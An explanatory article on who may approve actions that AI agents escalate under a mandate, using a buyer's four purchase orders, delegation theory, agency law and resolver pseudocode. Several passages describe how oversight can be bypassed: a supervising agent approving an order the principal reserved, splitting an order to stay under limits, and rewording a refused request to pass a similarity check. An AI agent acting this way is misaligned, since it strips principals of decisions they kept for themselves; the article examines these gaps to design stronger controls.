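# Who may resolve escalated decisions when an agent acts under a mandate

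## The parties and the decision at issue

An AI agent is software that uses a language model or a similar system to choose and carry out actions on someone else's behalf. It may order goods, change a database or send messages without anyone approving each step. The person or organisation that deploys it normally limits what it may do. When an action is outside those limits, or within them but in need of review, the agent or the software around it can hold the action and ask for a decision. Designers disagree about who may make that decision. Some send the question back to the person who granted the authority. Others accept an answer from an administrator, another agent, a checking program or even the business the agent is dealing with.

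### Principal, agent and mandate

The principal is the person or organisation whose authority the agent exercises. The word comes from the law of agency, in which the agent is a human being. In writing on AI, "agent" means the software, so a person in that role is called a "human agent".

Writers on AI agents also differ about who can be a principal. Yossif (2026) allows only natural persons in *Problem Statement*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Park and Siddique (2026), in *AI Agent Internet Architecture*, also count organisations, workloads, services and other agents. If software can be a principal, a supervising agent's approval may already count as a principal's approval, and the definition would determine who may approve a decision before anyone has argued the point.

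The mandate records the limits within which the principal lets the agent act. In Yossif's account, the principal signs it, and it may name permitted operations and counterparties, a value ceiling and a period of validity. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds that the principal can revoke the mandate and that an ordinary instruction does not widen it. If an agent with a $1,000 limit receives the message "buy the $1,800 printer", its limit is still $1,000. The principal can raise the limit only by amending the mandate through the same kind of act that created it.

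It is easy to confuse what an agent can do with what it is permitted to do. An agent that has a company card number can spend whatever the card allows, even if its mandate does not allow it. Bucci and Lu warn in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that where access controls are missing or patchy, systems act up to the limits of their abilities rather than their permissions.

An intermediary, either a person or a system, often sits between the principal and the acting agent. One example is a supervising agent that splits up a job and hands the pieces to other agents. Another is the approval application that AWS describes for its workflow service, where the reviewer clicks a button but the application holds the credentials and submits the reviewer's answer. Ferreira separates the principal from the "delegator", who assigns a task, and from the "owner", who keeps the agent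 running and can shut it down. A vendor may own an agent whose mandate comes from a customer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) also distinguishes the principal from a human operator who carries out approvals for the principal, so the person who enters an approval is not necessarily the one whose authority is at stake.

An escalation is an action put on hold for a decision that the acting agent may not make itself, and the resolver is whoever is entitled to approve or refuse it. Definitions vary, so two firms can both promise that their agents "escalate" risky actions and mean quite different things. UiPath, an automation company, uses the term in *Escalations* to mean routing a decision to a human. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as routing to a "higher-authority adjudicator", which may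 be a human, an agent with more authority or an external workflow. In the testing software described in *Tool Approval*, by the British government's AI security body, UK AISI, escalating means passing the request to the next approver in a chain, which may be a program.

### The moment of authorisation and the moment of execution

Yossif bases the whole problem on the time gap between authorisation and action. At T0, as the draft labels it, the principal is present, states an intention and signs the mandate. At a later moment, T1, the agent acts without the principal present, which is the purpose of delegating. One authorisation may cover thousands of later actions.

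AP2's *agent authorization*, part of Google's protocol for purchases by agents, describes one arrangement in which the parties rely on a "trusted surface", the interface that deals with the user, to draw up a mandate only after the user has consented. The user's consent therefore comes before the agent pays. When the agent does pay, its login shows that it received some authority at some point, but not that this order, from this supplier, at this price, falls within what the principal signed.

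Asking the principal before every action would close the gap but remove the benefit of having an agent. The alternative is to settle most cases beforehand. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the principal sets the boundaries of what the agent may do and the triggers that hand control back, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or a gradual drift away from the task. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) compares this to how institutions ratify rules rather than every individual act, and calls the resulting space a delegation envelope. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The more severe the action, the more confident the agent must be that it falls inside the envelope.

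Yossif distinguishes hard constraints, which no action may cross, from escalating constraints, which return the action to the principal "for fresh authorization". Under this definition, the principal resolves escalated decisions. The five-plane architecture does not specify who resolves them. Yossif's draft has no IETF endorsement, so neither usage is standard.

A fresh authorisation can also be narrow or broad. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which approval releases only the exact action that the responsible person saw. The pre-release software described in Overslash's *Approvals* lets the resolver choose between "allow once" and "allow & remember". The second option stores a standing rule that allows similar requests without further approval, so a resolver who picks it decides about future orders as well as the present one.

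### Why an agent stops

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, gives three reasons for bringing in a human: the action may exceed the agent's authority, a policy may require human approval however capable the agent is, or the agent may judge that it is too unsure of what to do.

A purchase above a spending limit clearly exceeds an agent's authority. Policy can also require review of a step the agent is permitted to take. Sato describes an agent that coordinates cancer care and is about to advance a patient's chemotherapy. The agent's permissions cover the step, but the rules specifically require review of chemotherapy, so the system suspends the step until the oncologist of record has reviewed it. An agent can also be uncertain while acting well within its limits, such as when it has money to spend but finds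 two suppliers with nearly the same name and cannot tell which one its principal meant.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines similar considerations into one rule. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its autonomous spending limit. The rule does not specify whom the agent should ask.

Who can usefully answer depends partly on why the agent stopped. If it has reached the limit of its authority, only someone who holds the authority it lacks can grant it. An agent that cannot tell two suppliers apart may have the authority it needs but lack a fact, which a colleague in accounts might know without being entitled to approve the purchase.

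Sato relies on a separate enforcement component, not just the agent, to hold an action. For several triggers, such as an exhausted budget, this component must act on observable conditions whether or not the agent has declared any doubt, because an agent that misjudges its own competence would otherwise never escalate.

### Dana's four orders

Dana buys equipment for her firm and may spend up to $50,000 of its money. She is a human agent of the firm and the principal of the software that buys for her. Her mandate lets a supervising agent place orders up to $5,000, but any order from a new supplier needs Dana's consent. Approving a new supplier's order is therefore a reserved decision, one that the mandate keeps for the principal even when the action is within the agent's other limits. The supervising agent has delegated routine buying to a purchasing agent with a limit of $1,000. The limits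 shrink at each step, which fits the principle that nobody can pass on more authority than they hold.

One morning the purchasing agent escalates four orders.

| Order | How it stands against the limits |
|---|---|
| $1,800 to a known supplier | Above the purchasing agent's $1,000, below the supervising agent's $5,000 |
| $7,200 to a known supplier | Above both agents' limits, below Dana's $50,000 |
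| $4,000 to a new supplier | Above the purchasing agent's $1,000, below the supervising agent's $5,000, but subject to Dana's exception for new suppliers |
| $60,000 | Above all three limits |

Several parties could answer. Dana could, as the principal, and so could a deputy she has named for when she is away. If the firm wants the requester and the approver to be separate people, an independent second person in the firm could answer. The supervising agent is the nearest candidate and the fastest. An automated reviewer, which checks requests against rules or uses a model to judge them, could answer at any hour.

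Sill's *Human in the loop* describes a less obvious candidate for resolving an escalated decision, the counterparty. Sill runs a checkout service for merchants who sell to agents. When one of a merchant's rules flags an order, the service holds it until an owner or administrator of the merchant's account approves or rejects it, so the person who reviews the purchase works for the seller. Approval leads to a charge on the buyer's card.

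Existing products already let more than one of these candidates resolve escalations. Under Overslash's rules, the user can always resolve an escalation, an administrator can resolve any escalation in the organisation, and an agent higher up the same chain can resolve one within its own permissions. The requesting agent can do so only if a human has switched on self-approval. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect third parties, separates three things to check: which principal the assistant represents, whether an approval is valid for that principal, and whether the action stays within scope. The difficulty in Dana's case is whose approval is valid for her, since nobody doubts whom the agents represent.

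### When the supervising agent answers for Dana

Suppose the firm's approval software lets the supervising agent approve the $4,000 order to the new supplier in Dana's place. The purchasing agent correctly stops because the order exceeds its $1,000 limit. The software holds the order and passes the question to the supervising agent, which compares $4,000 with its own limit of $5,000, treats the order as routine and approves it. The order goes out, and the log shows a request, a hold, a review and an approval, none of which Dana has seen.

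This sequence can occur without a malfunction. Overslash delays notifications for one minute, and if an agent higher in the chain resolves the request in that time, no human is notified. The product restricts such an agent to permissions it holds itself, but this protects Dana only if the stored permission includes her exception. Bucci and Lu point out that credentials often omit the conditions attached to the original grant. If the firm entered "$5,000" in the software but left the sentence about new suppliers in a policy document, the supervising agent appears to have all the authority the order needs.

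Dana's advance decision to give the supervising agent its authority did not cover this order, because she had excluded new suppliers. Perhaps she excluded them because an unknown company may turn out not to exist, a risk that the price of the order does not measure. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) asks that a chain of delegation among agents lead back to a human in a form that people can interpret. This chain does lead back to Dana, but that does not mean she decided on the order, and the approval removed the one check she had kept for herself.

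The mistake is hard to find from the log. Yossif observes that an audit log is a claim made by the same system that carried out the action, and such a claim can mislead even when every line is accurate. A sample entry in Flux7's *approval flow* lists a policy called "human_approval" and a user, "marc", as the approver, along with a supervisor's reasoning ("routine write operation") and a confidence score of 0.95. A reader cannot tell from the entry whether Marc or software made that judgement. Allowly's manual page for its approval interface, *POST /v1/escalations/{escalation_id}/resolve*, shows a record with the status "approved" and a manager's number, then warns developers to send the approval only after an approver has decided, which implies that a program could send it without a decision.

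A more detailed log helps if the details show who decided and under what authority. Overslash records whether a user, an agent or an automatic process triggered the execution, but deciding and executing are separate steps there, so the field does not identify who decided. Bucci and Lu recommend that logs record both the action and the authority behind it. The entry for Dana's order would read "approved by the supervising agent, under its authority to place orders up to $5,000". An auditor comparing that entry with the mandate would notice the missing consent, but only after the order had gone out. In course material from UT Austin, the receipt must identify which human released which effect. If the software had required that name before placing the order, it would have had to ask Dana.

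## Where the right to approve comes from

An approval gives an agent authority that it did not have before. Software does not create that authority. According to Bucci and Lu, an automated system can only exercise authority that it received from a principal who holds the right to act, or who received that right from someone else. The supervising agent's approval of Dana's $4,000 order fails for this reason, whatever the log contains. The same reasoning determines who may approve her other three orders, though it is not always Dana.

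### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that each step of delegation passes on no more authority than the giver holds. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a draft written for an IETF working group, makes it the first requirement for any system in which agents delegate to other agents. It is easiest to state with sets. Each party in Dana's case has a set of orders that it may place:

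- F, the firm: every order that the firm can lawfully place.
- D, Dana: orders up to $50,000.
- S, the supervising agent: orders up to $5,000 from suppliers the firm already uses.
- A, the purchasing agent: orders up to $1,000 from those suppliers.

Attenuation requires that A ⊆ S ⊆ D ⊆ F, where ⊆ means "is contained in". A delegation may shrink the set or leave it unchanged, but may not add to it. This holds for a chain of any length, so a tenth agent could not hold anything that Dana lacks. Reece also wants whoever receives a request to be able to check this from the credentials alone. In many present systems, only the issuer's own policy keeps a later agent within an earlier agent's limits, and an outsider has to trust that it does.

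*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026), another draft protocol, turns the rule into a procedure. The human principal signs a root mandate. Every later mandate must name the same principal, be signed by the agent that holds the mandate above it, permit only actions that the mandate above permits, and expire no later than that mandate does. A verifier makes these checks at each link, starting from the root, and one failure invalidates the whole chain.

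The procedure depends on how it tests whether one mandate is contained in another. Baur describes a permitted action by its type, the type of object it concerns and optional conditions. The containment test compares the two types but not the conditions, which is where a spending limit or Dana's rule about new suppliers would naturally go. A supervising agent could therefore issue an unconditional mandate to buy equipment, and it would pass the test even if the agent's own mandate had conditions. The test has to compare the sets of actions that the principal meant to permit, including any conditions on them.

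### What an approval adds

Suppose a resolver approves an order x that lies outside the purchasing agent's authority A. The agent's authority then grows to A ∪ {x}. The approval delegates authority for one order, and attenuation applies to it as to any other delegation, so the resolver must hold authority for x. The resolver also needs separate permission to pass that authority on, just as an employee with a security pass may enter the building but have no right to lend the pass to a friend.

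Attenuation does not determine who may answer when an agent lacks only a fact, such as which of two similarly named suppliers to use. For Dana's four orders the agent lacks authority, and the rule gives these results:

| Order | In the supervising agent's set? | In Dana's set? | Who can approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800, known supplier | Yes | Yes | Dana, or the supervising agent if the mandate lets it pass the authority on |
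| $7,200, known supplier | No | Yes | Dana, or someone above her |
| $4,000, new supplier | No, because Dana reserved it | Yes | Dana |
| $60,000 | No | No | Someone above Dana |

The supervising agent holds authority for the $1,800 order, so whether it may approve the order depends on whether it may pass that authority on. Dana let it give the purchasing agent a $1,000 limit, but she may have allowed only that delegation. If her mandate permits further delegation, a rule that only Dana may approve is a policy choice, which the firm might make because it doubts the supervising agent's judgement. Baur makes a similar choice for every case by barring language models from issuing mandates. Attenuation does not require such a rule, and the rule has limited effect because a supervising agent that may not approve the purchasing agent's $1,800 order can usually place the order itself. To prevent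 that, Dana would have to lower the supervising agent's own limit.

The supervising agent cannot approve the $7,200 order, even if Dana lets it delegate freely, because it cannot give authority it does not have. In this case, principal-only resolution follows from attenuation, provided that "principal" includes the people who gave Dana authority. But the rule applies to each order separately, so the supervising agent could approve the same purchase as two $3,600 orders, each within S, unless the mandate also caps the total for a supplier or a month.

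The $4,000 order is within the supervising agent's price limit, and only Dana's reservation keeps it out of S. A system can record the reservation by leaving new suppliers out of S. It can also include them on condition that Dana consents each time, which gives the same result as long as the condition stays attached. Reece therefore requires that a duty to obtain human approval be part of the delegated authority, and that later delegations may tighten the duty but never remove it. Approval by any accountable human other than the executing agent, including a colleague of Dana's, would satisfy Reece's requirement, but Dana's own mandate requires that the approval be hers. Her superiors could place the order themselves or give her new instructions, but they could not approve it under this mandate.

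Dana is the principal of both agents, so software that checks only for the principal's approval would let the $60,000 order through. It should not, because Dana cannot give her agents authority that the firm never gave her. Reece proposes testing every action against both the authority the agent received and what the principal may do, and allowing it only if it passes both tests. The firm's software has to both record Dana's answer and compare the order with D, then send the order to someone above her.

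### How access-control systems record authority

Access control is the part of computer security that determines whether a user or program may carry out an operation. Its older models of delegation were designed for people and ordinary programs, and the choice of model affects whether a reservation like Dana's remains in force.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992), written at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, presents a theory based on a relation called "speaks for". If one party speaks for another, a system may treat the first party's statements as coming from the other. The theory uses "principal" more broadly than agency law does, so a communication channel can be a principal, as can a compound that expresses a role or delegated authority. A computer that receives an approval over a channel determines whose authority supports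 it by deducing for whom the channel can speak.

If the firm's software records only that the supervising agent speaks for Dana, the agent's approval counts as Dana's, and she can't reserve any decisions for herself. The compound principals of Lampson and colleagues avoid this by treating "the supervising agent acting for Dana" as a different principal from "Dana", so the rule for new suppliers can require Dana's own approval. Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, put the theory into a working system that recognizes simple principals, groups, roles and delegations. They report that it ran efficiently enough for a substantial number of users, so a system can keep the distinction without becoming too slow.

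Many organisations use role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles (reviewed in Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*). A person who delegates a whole role passes on all its permissions. If the firm gives Dana and the supervising agent the role of "purchase approver", both can approve whatever that role covers. To keep the decision on new suppliers for Dana, the firm has to create a narrower role and give it to her alone.

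Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that roles are too static for agents because they cannot capture conditions such as the time or the device in use. They instead use relationship-based access control, which stores permissions as links in a graph. The basic query, Check(u, ℓ, o), tests whether user u has the relation ℓ to the object o. For Dana's firm, u might be the supervising agent, ℓ "may approve" and o the $4,000 order. A link can carry a condition, such as "the supplier is already known", and counts only if the software finds that the condition holds at the time of the query. Ibrahim and Li add their delegation rules to the organisation's existing rules and require both to allow an action, so no delegation from Dana could let an agent exceed the firm's $50,000 limit on her.

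A capability is a token that identifies a resource or an action and permits its holder to use that resource or take that action. Baur's version is valid for one session with one named agent and one type of action, and the receiving agent refuses a token that has expired or that it has seen before, so an approval cannot become a standing permission. The signature on the token identifies its issuer, typically the supervising agent, but only the chain of mandates can establish whether the issuer had the authority to grant that permission. Baur also does not allow a mandate to be widened while it is in use, so Dana would have to issue a new mandate to approve the $7,200 order under this protocol.

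Any of these models can fail when one agent serves several people. Suppose a colleague of Dana's also uses the supervising agent and lets it spend $10,000. The agent now has authority to approve a $7,200 order, but only for the colleague. If it uses that authority to approve Dana's order, it becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its authority for someone who has no claim to it. Surapani and colleagues therefore ask whose authority an agent is exercising, and for what task, rather than whether it holds a valid credential. Reece requires that the principal's identity pass unchanged along the whole chain. In Dana's case, S has to mean what the supervising agent may do for Dana.

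### Delegation across organisations

Software inside Dana's firm can look up anyone's limits, but the supplier's software usually cannot. It receives an order and an approval, and has to judge authority granted within another company, often one with which the supplier has no previous agreement.

Reece wants the supplier to be able to decide without contacting Dana's firm at the time of the order, because contacting the firm takes time and fails if its servers are down. To do this, the supplier needs trustworthy copies of the firm's cryptographic keys. There are technical ways to obtain a key, but it is harder to know that the key belongs to the company named on it. Reece concedes that no mechanism removes the need for an initial act of trust. Two companies that deal with each other repeatedly need to perform that act only once.

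Checking from stored copies also delays the effect of a revocation. If Dana withdraws the supervising agent's authority at noon and the supplier last updated its list at eleven, an order at half past twelve will look valid. Reece addresses this by setting a maximum age for the list, after which the supplier refuses. Conditions on the authority raise a similar problem, because Bucci and Lu expect organisations to interpret and enforce the same condition differently. Reece requires a supplier whose software does not recognise a condition such as "needs human approval" to treat the order as unauthorised. This protects Dana's reserved right of approval outside her firm, but it also blocks properly approved orders when the two companies' systems are incompatible.

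None of this helps if the purchasing agent logs in with Dana's credentials. Reece points out that no evidence could then establish that the approver was anyone other than the agent. Even a perfect technical record would not settle the question of legal authority. Blycha and colleagues observe that current protocols can establish technical authorisation, but not the legal authority under which an agent acted or whether anyone validly granted it.

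### Subagents and instructions in agency law

Courts have long dealt with chains of delegation among people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes the American rules. Courts rely on it, although a restatement is not a statute.

A human agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. Unlike set containment, this test depends on what the agent reasonably believes. If Dana had told a human assistant "you may order up to $5,000" and mentioned the exception for new suppliers only in a document that the assistant had no reason to read, the assistant might well have had actual authority to order from one. An assistant who knew of the exception would not. A principal who wants to reserve a decision therefore has to tell the person who would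 otherwise make it.

A subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the work the agent agreed to do for the principal. The agent may appoint one only with actual or apparent authority to do so, the same condition that decided the $1,800 order. The Restatement also makes the appointing agent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, which attenuation does not. A human supervisor who let a junior buyer overspend would have to answer to Dana for it.

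Under the Restatement, a human agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". By default, only the principal can resolve an escalated decision, but in law, as in access control, the principal can allow others to do so. Dana could therefore name a colleague whose approval counts as hers for orders within her limit.

### Apparent authority

A firm sometimes has to pay a supplier for an order even when nobody with the right to approve it did so. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound if the other party reasonably believes that the person it deals with has authority, and can trace that belief to something the principal did.

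Because the belief must be traceable to the principal, a claim cannot rest on the intermediary's word alone. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates this with *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*. Albert Arillotta e-mailed a railway company to buy old railcars for scrap, and gave the impression that he acted for Recovery Express. He collected the cars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. Recovery Express had given him an e-mail address with its domain name, but no position in the company. The court held that the address alone could not support a reasonable belief that he could commit the company to such a purchase. Otherwise, any employee with a company address, including the night watchman, could sign contracts for the company as its president can.

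*Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* had the opposite outcome. Edison's company hired singers for recitals that compared live voices with its recordings. It privately told its human agent to promise payment only out of the revenue from each recital, but he promised payment without that condition, as was usual for recitals. The company was bound by his promise because it had placed him in a position where singers would expect ordinary terms.

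The supervising agent's message saying it is authorised to approve $7,200 is not evidence of anything Dana's firm has done. If the firm has paid for twenty such orders without complaint, the supplier has a much better argument that the firm is bound. The argument could be stronger still for the $60,000 order if the firm has given Dana a senior title and a supplier would expect someone with that title to spend that much. The supplier's reasonable belief gives Dana the power to bind the firm, but not the right to approve the order. She would breach her duty to the firm by approving it, because a human agent must act only within actual authority.

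Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. It ends when the other party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorised, so a firm that revokes an agent's mandate and tells nobody may still have to honour later orders. Reece's supplier faces a technical version of this problem, because its list of revocations is an hour old and may omit a recent one.

### Approval after the act

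A principal can also approve an act after it has taken place, which lawyers call ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) quotes a definition under which the act is "given effect as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". If the supervising agent has wrongly approved the $4,000 order, Dana can ratify it. She cannot ratify the $60,000 order on the firm's behalf, for the same reason she could not have approved it beforehand, but someone above her can.

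Ratifying an agent's conduct demands more of the principal than granting general authority. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal may authorise an agent in broad terms, but a ratification must identify the conduct it covers and rest on knowledge of all material facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, calls for a "conscious and affirmative decision" by the principal. Dana would have to know that the supplier is new. If she clicks "OK" on a monthly summary of forty orders that does not mention this, she probably has not ratified anything.

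Dana's silence is harder to interpret. DeMott notes that courts may infer consent when a principal knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act, so Dana may adopt the order by unpacking and using the goods. Legal systems disagree about the effect of silence when the other party has asked for an answer. German law treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law treated a failure to reply in time as ratification, but a later version reversed the rule.

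Ratification also gives the principal an advantage over the supplier. DeMott compares it to an option, because the principal can wait to see whether prices rise or fall before deciding whether to be bound. Under American law, the supplier can withdraw until the principal ratifies. In English law, ratification applies from the time of the original act, so a withdrawal in the meantime has no effect.

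If a firm lets its agents act first and collects approvals later, the principal decides from a worse position. Dana can refuse at no cost before the order is placed, but afterwards the goods may be on their way, and she may accept them because a dispute would cost more. DeMott reports that in the United States a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss keeps any claim against the agent who caused it. Dana has nobody to claim against because her supervising agent is software.

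### Software is not an agent in law

The doctrines above apply to persons. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. DeMott explains that this is because a program cannot hold rights or owe obligations. She regards an "electronic agent" as a tool of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, and finds the same view in the official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. She was writing in 2006, as the Restatement went to press, about programs that transact within fixed constraints.

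On this view, the chain of authority in Dana's firm is much shorter than it looks. Because neither program is a person, the supervising agent has not appointed a subagent and cannot owe Dana anything for the purchasing agent's mistakes. The test of actual authority is also hard to apply, since it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Ratification is hard to apply too. The American Law Institute reports a case in which the court held that four companies could not have ratified a marketing business's unlawful text messages, because the business was not their agent and did not claim to be. If the purchasing agent is a tool, its order is arguably the firm's own act from the start, so there is nothing to ratify.

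A firm may be more exposed to liability for a program than for an employee. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee's wrongdoing by proving that the employee was pursuing a private venture. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not comparable to such an employee, even if it does something its user never anticipated. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, when it rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues cite that case and *Mobley v Workday*, in which an American court allowed a claim that the company selling AI screening software, rather than the software itself, had acted as an employer's agent.

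An article in Communications of the ACM proposes changing the rule to treat sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents of their principals, so that established law protects users and third parties. Dana's supplier could then rely on apparent authority in the ordinary way. The change would do less for Dana, because principals are protected partly by the fact that a human agent can be dismissed or sued. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems that AI agents create, including discretion and loyalty, but doubts that the law's usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

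*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science and law agree fairly well on how to keep an agent to what its principal wants. Computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the people on the other side of the transaction. The formula A ⊆ S ⊆ D ⊆ F has the same gap because it leaves out the supplier. It can show that nobody with authority approved the $7,200 order, but not that the firm is free not to pay. If both programs are tools, their limits of $5,000 and $1,000 are settings in the firm's own equipment, and they restrain an order only if the software enforces them before the order goes out.

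## How principal-only resolution works

A mandate's limits only take effect if software stops orders that cross them. Under principal-only resolution, the same software checks who answers the escalated decision and accepts approval only from the principal. Dana's $4,000 order to a new supplier is the easiest example to follow because she has reserved that decision for herself.

### From the hold to the purchase

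The purchasing agent sends the order to a control component, a program that every order must pass through before it reaches a supplier. The component finds that the supplier is not on the firm's list and holds the order. It then creates a request, a record that contains its own number, the exact order, the reason for the hold, the principal's identity and a deadline. The request starts in the state "pending".

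Published designs handle the remaining steps differently. Sill and Allowly are small vendors, and BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, for controlling agents in high-stakes and regulated work, is a version 0.9 draft. These sources show what designers can build, but they are weak evidence of what most firms do.

One difference between Sill and Sato is how much the component holds. In Sill, it stops only the order in question, stores it, gives the agent a reference number and charges nobody. If the agent submits an equivalent order, it gets the same number back, so it cannot fill the queue with copies. In Sato, while a request is pending, the component rejects every action that would change the record at issue, whichever agent asks and whatever its permissions, although agents may still read records and plan. If the record is the order itself, the supervising agent cannot place it while Dana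 is deciding. The agent could still write a new order for the same goods, and the component would have to identify the two as one purchase.

The component then identifies the resolver. It should take Dana's name from the mandate and ignore anything the agent wrote about who should resolve the decision, since the agent could otherwise choose anyone. Sato also forbids showing the agent the list of people who may answer, and the agent learns only that its action is on hold.

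When an answer arrives, the component has to establish who sent it. Under Sato's draft, the person signs the answer with a cryptographic key registered in their name. Sill relies on the logged-in session of an owner or administrator. With Allowly, the customer's application logs in with its own token and fills in the approver's number as text, so the service can establish which application answered but has to trust that application about which manager decided. The sample server for BIAN's protocol requires no login until the operator sets a secret. This open setting is for development and testing, and a firm that forgot to change it would have no check on who answers.

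Common login standards do not fill this gap. *OAuth*, which many services use to give one program access to another, lets a program act within a stated scope. An extension can require a human to log in again before a sensitive operation. But *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another internet draft, points out that neither leaves lasting proof that a named person approved the exact action that followed.

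The component records a valid answer as "approved" or "refused". Sato requires the log entry to identify the person, the decision and the mandate the agent was acting under. If the deadline passes without an answer, the request becomes "expired". The component drops a refused or expired order and releases an approved one.

By then, the mandate or the firm's rules may have changed. Allowly therefore makes the application ask for permission again after an approval, and each approval yields only one "allow". In BIAN's protocol, the service that carries out the action can repeat the checks just before acting, including whether anyone has revoked the agent's authority. Sill, by contrast, sends the stored order to payment without running the merchant's rules again. The firm may also no longer need the order. If it cancels the project that needed the equipment while Dana's request is pending, Sato's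 component ends the agent's session, cancels the request and notifies anyone who has already received it.

### The resolver check

In the pseudocode below, `may_refuse` lists the parties the firm allows to refuse, including Dana. `authority(p)` is the set of orders p may place, which for Dana is D.

```
function resolve(request, answer):
    sender = authenticate(answer)
    if sender is unknown:
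        return "rejected: sender not authenticated"

    lock(request)          # one answer at a time, until return

    if request.state == PENDING and now > request.deadline:
        request.state = EXPIRED

    if request.state != PENDING:
        log(sender, answer, "request already closed")
        return request.state            # no further effect

    if answer.order != request.order:
        return "rejected: answer concerns another order"

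    if answer.decision == REFUSE and sender in may_refuse:
        request.state = REFUSED
    else if answer.decision == APPROVE
            and sender == request.principal
            and request.order in authority(sender):
        request.state = APPROVED
    else:
        log(sender, answer, "no right to decide")
        return "rejected: request unchanged"

    log(sender, answer, request.state)
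    return request.state
```

An approval must pass an identity test, which stops the supervising agent from approving the $4,000 order, and an authority test, which stops Dana from approving the $60,000 one. If someone without the right to decide answers, the request stays pending, so Dana can still decide after a mistaken approval by the supervising agent.

The states "approved", "refused" and "expired" are final, so an agent that wants a refused order reconsidered has to raise a new request. Sato has a rule to stop agents from just rewording the old one. After one kind of refusal, the agent's new statement of its goal must differ from every earlier one by at least 30% of its text, or a classifier must find that the meaning has changed enough. The 30% test measures wording, so an agent could pass it by describing the same order at greater length.

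Two answers can also conflict. Dana might approve the order from her phone just as the supervising agent refuses it because the month's budget is tight. The lock makes the component process one answer first, and that answer stands. Sill and Allowly work this way and return an error to whoever sent the contradictory answer. Both treat a repeat of the same answer as harmless, so someone who clicks "approve" twice on a slow connection does not pay twice. Sato rejects even an identical repeat and logs it so an auditor can see the attempt.

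If the first answer stands and the supervising agent's refusal arrives a second before Dana's approval, her approval has no effect. The firm can fix this by notifying Dana of every refusal she didn't make and letting her reopen the order. If her approval arrives first, a later refusal from the supervising agent should not cancel it, because that would let an intermediary override her. Dana should be able to withdraw her approval until the order goes out, for the same reason that she can revoke the mandate.

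### Rights over a request

An actor with no right to approve a request may still have a good reason to see it or add to it. The allocation below would suit Dana's firm. "Platform" means the business that runs the approval software.

| Actor | Raise | See | Add information | Withdraw | Refuse | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Yes | Its own requests | Yes, under its own name | Yes, its own requests | No | No |
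| Supervising agent | Yes | Requests from agents below it | Yes, under its own name | Yes, for agents below it | Yes, with notice to Dana | No |
| Platform | When a rule requires it | What it needs for delivery and checking | Facts from its own records | When the task has ended | When a fixed rule forbids the action | No |
| Deputy | Yes | While standing in for Dana | Yes | No | While standing in for Dana | Only on terms Dana set in advance |
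| Principal | Yes | Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within her own authority |

Withdrawing means the requesting side no longer wants the action, while refusing is a decision about the action. Sill shows why the right to withdraw matters. A held order there ends in approval, rejection or timeout, all on the merchant's side, and the current version does not notify the buyer's agent of the outcome. An agent that gives up waiting could buy the same equipment elsewhere. If the merchant then approves the held order, Dana's firm pays for both.

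The right to see a request can be separate from the right to decide it. In Sill, a "reviewer" can read the queue but cannot resolve anything in it, and a "viewer" cannot open the queue. The list omits the buyer's contact details, and the service logs each time someone reveals them.

BIAN's *Raise escalation notice* lets any authorised agent raise a notice about a task, even one that another agent is carrying out. If the notice requests quarantine, the task stops at once, without human agreement. If it requests escalation to a human, the task waits for a human approver. According to BIAN's *Get escalation notice*, a "resolving authority" later upholds or dismisses the notice, wholly or in part. BIAN lists permission to write approvals separately, so a firm can let an agent stop other agents' work without letting it approve any.

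This difference follows from attenuation. Whoever approves an order must hold authority for it, but a party that refuses one passes on no authority. A mistaken refusal is also usually easier to undo than a mistaken approval. Dana can ask for a refused order again tomorrow, but if the firm pays $4,000 to a company that turns out not to exist, it may never get the money back.

Wrongful refusals can still do harm, such as letting a discount lapse or leaving a machine idle for lack of a part. Sato treats the hold itself as a possible means of attack, because anyone who can trigger one can block changes to a record for as long as the request lasts. The draft therefore requires a limit on how often an agent may escalate. For escalations about an agent that has departed from its declared plan, the limit is five per session in any ten minutes.

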